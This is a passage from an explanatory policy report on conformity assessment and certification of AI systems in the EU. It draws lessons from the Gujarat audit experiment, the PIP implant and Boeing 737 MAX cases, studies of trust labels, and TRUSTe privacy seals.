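| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The difference therefore came from the terms of the work, not from more honest firms joining the new system.

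About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Capping a few extremely high readings in the old system reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The dirtiest plants also risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

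The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat readings together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked their readings, and a reputation for leniency would stay valuable if plants could still choose their auditors. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at that point, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

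The results may not carry over fully to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney again, and a second laboratory could do much the same with the Hamburg gate, but two competent assessors of CV-ranking software might honestly choose different measures. Notified bodies also face closer supervision than small firms selling audits below cost, and the researchers warn against assuming the same results in other sectors. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors can routinely misreport even when rotation, recertification and the threat of losing a licence are all in place.

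### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants that carried the CE marking. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of the implants in 2004. From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with an undeclared gel, which French inspectors discovered in March 2010. By then, TÜV had visited PIP 13 times since 1997, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The newspaper reports that about 30,000 women in France had the implants and that more than 18,000 of these women had them removed.

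PIP's own records contained a strong clue. France's highest civil court noted in May 2023 that PIP had bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but had made about 20,000 implants that year (Cour de cassation, 2023). PIP deleted purchases of the undeclared gel from its database but did not falsify its figures for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department without noticing the discrepancy. PIP's employees hid the undeclared gel only when they knew auditors were coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud.

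TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that it was itself a victim, pointing out that the criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding it. It adds that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. The Court of Justice partly accepted this argument about scope in *Schmitt*.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps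 necessary to fulfil its obligations.

The Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the device. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that national law determines whether those people can claim compensation from the notified body. Schmitt lost in the German courts later that year.

French courts have been more favourable to patients, but slow and inconsistent. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. The highest court quashed that judgment in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In another case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), it ordered payments of €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, which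 would total about €40 million.

In May 2023, the highest court upheld the findings that TÜV had breached its duties but quashed parts of both 2021 judgments because the start dates they set for its liability did not fit the evidence. The Aix court had made TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court had started the period in September 2006, although the purchase records were already suspicious in 2004. The highest court sent the issue of compensation back to an appeal court in Lyon, 13 years after the fraud was discovered. In two 2024 rulings, it again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

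The evidence on independence concerns TÜV's French sister company, which supplied auditors for the work. In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation upheld findings that these auditors had played down the faults they recorded and recommended keeping the certificate. Their firm had also grown closer to PIP and set the fee that PIP paid the notified body. According to TÜV's appeal, the Paris court had also relied on other facts, including that two auditors had handled the financial side of the certification and that PIP had received a 31% discount on a training course because an auditor attended. TÜV replied that most of this happened after 2006 and did not prove a lack of independence.

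Failures of competence, scope and independence all contributed. Auditors overlooked a discrepancy in records they had checked, the routine procedure did not require surprise visits or product tests, and one of the firms had become too close to the client. The judgments do not establish that an auditor paid by someone else would have compared the amount of gel with the number of implants.

A similar fraud is possible with AI. The Tallinn company could show its notified body one face-matching model and install a cheaper one in the stadium. An assessor who arrived unannounced could compare the installed model's digital fingerprint with the certified model's, but only if the scheme provided for such visits.

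### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's relationship with its assessors was even closer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who represented the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

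The House Transportation Committee blamed both Boeing and the regulator. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the final report as citing "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the final report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general also found serious weaknesses in how the FAA delegated and oversaw the work.

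Boeing employees who represented the FAA did face a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure. But the inquiries also found other causes. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee criticised faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, which is a failure of competence. Good Morning America quotes the committee's finding that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny. Boeing thereby helped limit the scope of the FAA's review of its own work.

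Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, even though the FAA was not a private certifier competing for Boeing's business. Removing the commercial contract therefore does not guarantee independence, because a public authority can also become too close to a company it depends on for information. The head of the FAA conceded there was room for improvement but denied that the system was broken. Congress still changed the system in December 2020, requiring the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who represent the agency.

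Those employees at least had a duty to the regulator. When the Milan company assesses its own software under internal control, the people who do the work answer only to the company.

### What the usual safeguards change

The AI Act and other product rules rely on several safeguards against this conflict. Most still let the client choose and pay the assessor, whereas the Gujarat researchers took both roles away from the client.

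| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Does anyone repeat the assessor's measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system in Gujarat | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Yes, a random 20% |
| Article 31 of the AI Act | The provider | The provider | Not required |
| Accreditation visits | The provider | The provider | Not routinely |
| Unannounced inspections | The provider | The provider | No, the assessor rechecks the provider |
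| Rotation | The provider, who must switch at intervals | The provider | No |
| Liability and insurance | The provider | The provider | Perhaps in court, after harm |
| Assessment for the AI Office | The Commission | The provider | Not required |

Article 31 bans the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as helping to design the system under assessment, and requires notified bodies to document how they protect their impartiality. The EU's model provisions for product laws forbid linking assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments, but Article 31 does not expressly do so. The general duty of impartiality should rule out a bonus for each certificate, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce.

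Accreditation visits are the closest equivalent to the repeat readings in Gujarat, because an outsider examines the certifier's work. But accreditors mostly read files and watch assessors who know they are being watched. The Gujarat auditors did not know which of their readings someone would check. An accreditor could copy this by choosing a few certified products at random and having another laboratory repeat the main tests.

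Unannounced inspections would have helped against PIP, and EU medical device law now requires at least one every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act mentions only periodic audits. Unannounced inspections make it harder for a client to deceive its certifier, but they give a certifier that fears losing the client no reason to report what it finds.

Gujarat already required plants to change auditors after three years, but 29% of audits still falsely reported compliance. A plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. EU medical device law generally limits a lead auditor to three consecutive years with the same manufacturer, which can prevent personal ties, but the notified body keeps the manufacturer as a client.

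Liability gives a certifier a financial reason to be careful, and Article 31 requires notified bodies to carry insurance unless the state takes on the liability. Insurance makes victims more likely to receive their money, but it weakens the certifier's incentive unless the insurer charges careless certifiers more. Compensation also comes late. In February 2023, a French court awarded 13 PIP patients an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). By then the auditors' mistakes were well over a decade old, whereas the accuracy bonus in Gujarat affected pay for current work.

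The AI Office's procedure does the most to protect independence, because the provider does not choose its assessor. The provider still pays, but this matters less if it cannot reward a lenient assessor with more work. A member state could protect independence further by assigning notified bodies at random, collecting a fixed fee from each provider and paying the bodies itself.

That would also have drawbacks. Only a few bodies may hold the right codes for a given system, and the one assigned might have a long waiting list. Certifiers would have less reason to work quickly or improve their service. An assessor also needs time to learn how a complex product works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit such cases. They tentatively estimate that the reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but nobody has made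 a comparable estimate for AI.

### The certifiers' defence

Certifiers reply that leniency would be bad business because they depend on trust. Suppose a certifier has 500 clients who each pay €20,000 a year. Passing one doubtful product protects €20,000 of its annual income, but losing its accreditation could cost it €10 million a year. The certifier would therefore lose money on average if passing the product carried more than a one in 500 chance of losing its accreditation. A small firm with five clients has much less to lose, so large certifiers may well be more reliable than the Gujarat auditors.

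Duflo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that reputation should work better in markets with few auditors, and they found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they point to recent American cases in which even very concentrated markets did not keep reporting reliable without oversight. Credit rating agencies are the best-known example.

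The calculation also treats the certifier as a single decision-maker, but an account manager whose job depends on keeping one large client may have different incentives from the head office. A certifier can also have two reputations, because the public wants it to be strict while a company with a weak product, which chooses the certifier, wants it to be lenient. Sellers of privacy seals face the same temptation to be lenient, as would the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose.

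The threat of losing accreditation deters bad work only if someone is likely to notice it. The Gujarat auditors could lose their certification too, but the regulator treated its review of their reports as mostly a formality. An authority may also hesitate to close a large notified body if thousands of products depend on its certificates.

Notified bodies for medical devices have refused applications, but most often because these were incomplete or outside their designation, which is weak evidence that they would fail a poor product. Their long waiting lists are perhaps more reassuring, because a body with more applicants than it can handle loses little by refusing one. Notified bodies for AI may not have this protection, since most high-risk systems go through internal control and there may be few clients to compete for.

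### Why known failures say little about the true rate

Finally, the number of known certification failures depends on both how many certificates are bad and how many of the bad ones someone discovers. So although certifiers can point out that scandals like PIP are rare among the many thousands of certificates they issue, bad certificates may be much more common. Suppose one certificate in 1,000 is known to be bad. The true rate is 0.2% if people discover half of all bad certificates, and 5% if they discover only one in 50.

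For years, PIP's rupture rate looked normal. In their appeal, the TÜV companies cited an official report finding that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers. The French authorities noticed an increase only at the end of 2009. Anyone who had counted known failures in 2008, five years into the fraud, would have recorded PIP's certificate as a success.

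AI systems can fail even less visibly. A patient with a ruptured implant eventually sees a doctor, but an applicant whom the software wrongly ranked last sees only a rejection. Judging certifiers by known failures can also be unfair, since some manufacturers hide their fraud so well that no reasonable assessor would have found it.

Random rechecks would give a better estimate. If an authority drew 300 certificates at random, had independent laboratories repeat the main tests and found no serious faults, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of certificates had any that those tests could detect. That sample would be less than 2% of the medical device certificates that Team-NB's members had issued by the end of 2025. If certifiers did not know which certificates the authority would draw, the rechecks would also give them a reason to be careful with every certificate.

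## What certification marks tell buyers and the public

Even if random rechecks found that nearly every certificate was sound, a mark could still mislead people who assume it covers more than the certifier examined. A hospital manager who sees "certified AI" in a brochure may assume that somebody has measured how often the product makes mistakes, when often nobody outside the company has.

### What stands behind three kinds of mark

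Once the high-risk duties apply, every high-risk system that needs a conformity assessment must carry the CE marking. The marking therefore cannot help a buyer choose between two lawful products, and is most useful for spotting systems that unlawfully lack it.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is voluntary and applies to an organisation. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a sales page by the certifier Bureau Veritas, describes it as independent verification that the organisation has effective processes to govern AI and manage its risks. Certificates typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to the trade website AI CERTs.

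Voluntary marks for products and ethics vary most. The engineers' association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which covers matters such as transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, offers the Digital Trust Label. As Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) describe in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, outside auditors check a digital service, such as a chatbot, against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. A separate committee then reviews the auditors' report, and the company has to correct any faults before it receives the label. Reliability here includes keeping the service running, which a chatbot can do while giving wrong answers.

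| | CE marking on a high-risk AI system | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Digital Trust Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The provider affixes it, in some cases after a notified body's assessment | A certifier, which may or may not be accredited | A certification committee, after an outside audit |
| What someone examined | The system and the provider's quality management | The organisation's procedures for managing AI | One digital service, against 35 criteria |
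| How long it holds | Four or five years for a notified body's certificate; no fixed term under internal control | Typically three years | Three years, with two audits |
| How to check it | Look up the notified body in NANDO and, for most Annex III systems, the product in the EU database | Read the scope, then check the certifier's accreditation | Ask the foundation which service it covers and until when |

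### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no error rate

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like an ISO 9001 certificate, covers a company's procedures. Auditors might read test reports to see whether the company follows its procedures, but they would not repeat the tests. The Utrecht company, whose triage tool misses 5 of every 100 urgent patients, could hold the same certificate as a rival whose tool misses 15.

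The scope can also be narrower than a buyer expects. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Customers use Bedrock to build applications on AI models. If the Utrecht company rented its language model through Bedrock, it could truthfully tell hospitals that its tool ran on a certified service, even though AWS's auditors would never have seen the tool.

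AWS received its certificate before ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers in this field. A buyer relying on an early certificate could reasonably ask whether an accreditor has since assessed the certifier against that standard.

Autischer and colleagues also caution that the certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. EN 18286 is the standard that gives this presumption for the provider's quality management.

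It is hard to find out how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives worldwide totals for 16 management-system standards, from 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 to 26 for ISO 29001, but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001. AI CERTs names Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among the holders based on press releases, which don't show how many organisations are certified. Without a total, buyers cannot judge whether a supplier's certificate is unusual or routine.

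### Do labels make people trust AI more?

Certification marks usually raise people's trust in an AI system, at least when researchers ask them to imagine using it. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, representative of the population by age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes scenario (a diagnosis, a job application or a loan) and one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendations. They rated the AI from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated the same AI again as if it had the label.

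| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The effects were small to medium (Hedges' g, the difference in standard deviations, ranged from 0.27 to 0.51). The same people gave both ratings, so some may have raised the second one just because they could see what the researchers were testing.

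The researchers also interviewed 12 people, who often misunderstood what the label covered. Eleven said the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

In a preregistered online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The seals participants understood least were those for verification, which was what they most wanted.

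In *Beyond Black Boxes*, the largest of the newer studies, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with an invented label for trustworthy AI, measuring trust and intention to use on seven-point scales. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job through an AI system, and those who saw the label rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised the competence rating by 2.06 points, and a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63.

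Both samples were recruited through social media and direct messages. The third experiment is better evidence because its 846 participants were broadly representative of the British population. Trust in the system's competence averaged 5.06 with the detailed label and 4.27 without it, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Intention to use the system averaged 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, the researchers found no sign that the label worked better when the stakes were high.

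The label also lowered ratings of a competing system. Participants in the third experiment rated a second AI system, which never had a label. Those who had a labelled system to compare it with rated its competence at 3.92, and the others rated it at 4.21. The researchers told everyone that the second system had "not received a certification label", which few real products advertise. The effect may therefore be weaker in the market, but it could still disadvantage small companies that cannot afford certification.

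The description of the issuer may explain part of the disagreement with Wischnewski and colleagues. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after experts verified the system. Most people would find such an issuer credible, but real buyers often see only a logo.

### Does trust rise for the right systems?

A certification mark helps people trust the right systems only if it makes them rely more on good systems than on bad ones. A mark that raises nurses' trust in a good triage tool and a bad one by the same amount increases sales without helping patients. The experiments by Scharowski and de Almeida could not measure whether marks help people trust the right systems, because the systems were imaginary and had no actual quality.

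In a 2026 experiment, 644 participants used an AI that identified bacterial infestation. Researchers varied how reliable the AI was and whether it was certified. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, reliability mattered most. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, and this lowered their trust.

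According to the same summary, certification also led users of the unreliable system to follow its correct advice more often. Someone who obeyed every recommendation would also follow all the correct ones, so this increase alone doesn't show better judgement. Users would also have to reject the wrong advice. In this design, good and bad systems could both be certified, so the certificate didn't help users tell them apart.

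In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested information that did separate good systems from bad. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. The researchers designed good systems to be right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, despite their poor training data.

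The table shows how likely a correct answer is, given those figures. The researchers assumed that people deciding alone would be correct about 55% of the time.

| Bad systems among the ten | Picking a system blindly | Picking one with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

With six bad systems, delegating is a mistake without the score but a good choice with it. With nine, three of the four high-scoring systems are bad, so people do better to ignore the score and decide for themselves.

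Participants used the scores fairly well, avoiding many of the bad systems. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when nine of the ten were bad. The scores changed which systems people chose, but not how often they delegated. A separate group learned exactly which systems were good. They still delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though a good system would have been right far more often than they were.

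This is the best evidence that a simple, imperfect signal can help people judge which systems to trust. But the researchers ensured that good systems scored high more often than bad ones. Real certifiers have to achieve that through their own assessments, and applicants choose whether to be assessed.

### What happened with privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an American company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether those sites deserved more trust than others. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs it found on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

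Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* covers more than 500,000 popular sites. SiteAdvisor's data marked 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Sites that collect personal data may be more likely both to want a privacy seal and to misuse the data, but the difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and appeared to be a limited positive signal.

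Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His measure also differed from TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send people hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. He argued that ordinary users take a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. The study is therefore a fairer test of what people read into the mark than of whether TRUSTe applied its own criteria.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. Edelman noted that TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years, and that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any required a member to change anything.

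In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised. The agency also said TRUSTe had let clients describe it as non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, approved in March 2015, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015).

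### How a seal can attract the wrong applicants

Economists call this problem adverse selection. It can arise even if the certifier never takes a bribe:

1. Customers cannot see which sites are honest, so a seal brings in business.
2. A dishonest site may gain more from the seal, because well-known honest sites already have customers' trust.
3. If the criteria are easy to meet, the seal costs a dishonest site no more than an honest one.
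4. Dishonest sites therefore apply more often.
5. The certifier earns a fee for each seal and, as Edelman (2006) points out, nothing for rejecting an applicant, so it has little reason to keep them out.

Suppose there are 9,700 honest sites and 300 dishonest ones, and that 5% of the honest sites and 10% of the dishonest ones apply for a seal. If all 485 honest applicants and all 30 dishonest ones pass, 5.8% of certified sites are dishonest, compared with 2.8% of uncertified sites, so a customer would do better to avoid the seal.

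If the certifier catches half of the dishonest applicants and rejects nobody else, 3% of sites are dishonest both with and without the seal, so the seal is useless to customers. It is evidence of honesty only if the certifier catches more than half. In general, a seal should raise a customer's trust only if honest sites are more likely to hold it than dishonest ones.

The same example shows why TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate was a weak defence. A certifier that turned away 12% of these 515 applicants would reject about 62, roughly twice the number of dishonest ones. If it chose well, it would reject all 30 dishonest applicants. But if it rejected applicants for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as missing forms, the share of dishonest applicants would be about the same in the certified group as in the original pool.

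Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive if customers learn slowly. The first members are reputable, so people come to trust the mark, and dishonest sites then profit from that trust until it fades. If customers recognized the seal as worthless sooner, they would presumably ignore it, and nobody would pay for one.

A company whose hiring software has had bad press may want a voluntary AI ethics mark more than a company with a good reputation does, and weak criteria would let it have one. The CE marking largely avoids this problem because it is compulsory for good and bad providers alike.

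### Designing a more informative mark

A graded label could distinguish a triage tool that misses 5% of urgent patients from one that misses 15%, a difference that a pass mark hides. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and sent more customers to the better ones. They also cite healthcare, where public report cards led providers to select their patients. An AI company could similarly leave difficult cases out of its test data, so the certifier has to control the test.

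A label can be longer without being more informative. The detailed label in de Almeida's experiment raised trust by listing principles, but it gave no figures about the system. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) valued AI labels because they were quick to understand, but some worried that technical metrics would overwhelm ordinary users. A sensible compromise would be a label that shows a grade and links to the measured figures.

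A grade also has to be based on something measurable. The US telecommunications agency NTIA cites Energy Star, the American mark for efficient appliances, in its case for certifying AI. A laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, and nearly everyone agrees that less is better. The Hamburg gate's error rates are almost as easy to measure and agree on. There is much less agreement on how to measure the fairness of CV-ranking software, so a single grade would hide which measure was chosen.

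Public registers would help buyers check whether a mark is genuine and what it covers. *Trust in data processing*, from the German research institute WIK, identified 49 seals and certificates potentially relevant to small and medium-sized companies in Germany, and found that buyers often cannot judge whether one suits them without their own research. The label experiments did not test whether people would consult a register. Probably few job applicants would, but a register lets one competent outsider check a mark on behalf of everyone else, if it also records withdrawn certificates. Edelman could do his study partly because the certifiers published their member lists.

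The mark should state its scope and expiry date. For the triage tool, it might name the version, the kind of hospital where the tool was tested and the date of the next review. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, reports that the lay users preferred annual checks, while the experts wanted checks tied to updates. Checks tied to updates suit software better. A digital mark could link to the register and lapse automatically unless the certifier entered a new review. If TRUSTe's seals had worked like that, customers would not have waited years for a regulator to discover the missing reviews.

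Certifiers could also publish how many applicants they refuse and why, so that readers can tell whether refusals reflect dangerous products or missing paperwork. The evidence for publishing refusals is indirect. Erlei and colleagues report that when food companies may choose whether to publish nutritional information, those with good products tend to do so and those with bad ones often do not. Voluntary certification has the same gap, because the public cannot distinguish a company that failed from one that never applied. But naming every refused applicant might deter careful companies from applying, and many refusals concern incomplete files. Certifiers could therefore name a company only when they withdraw a certificate the public may already have relied on.
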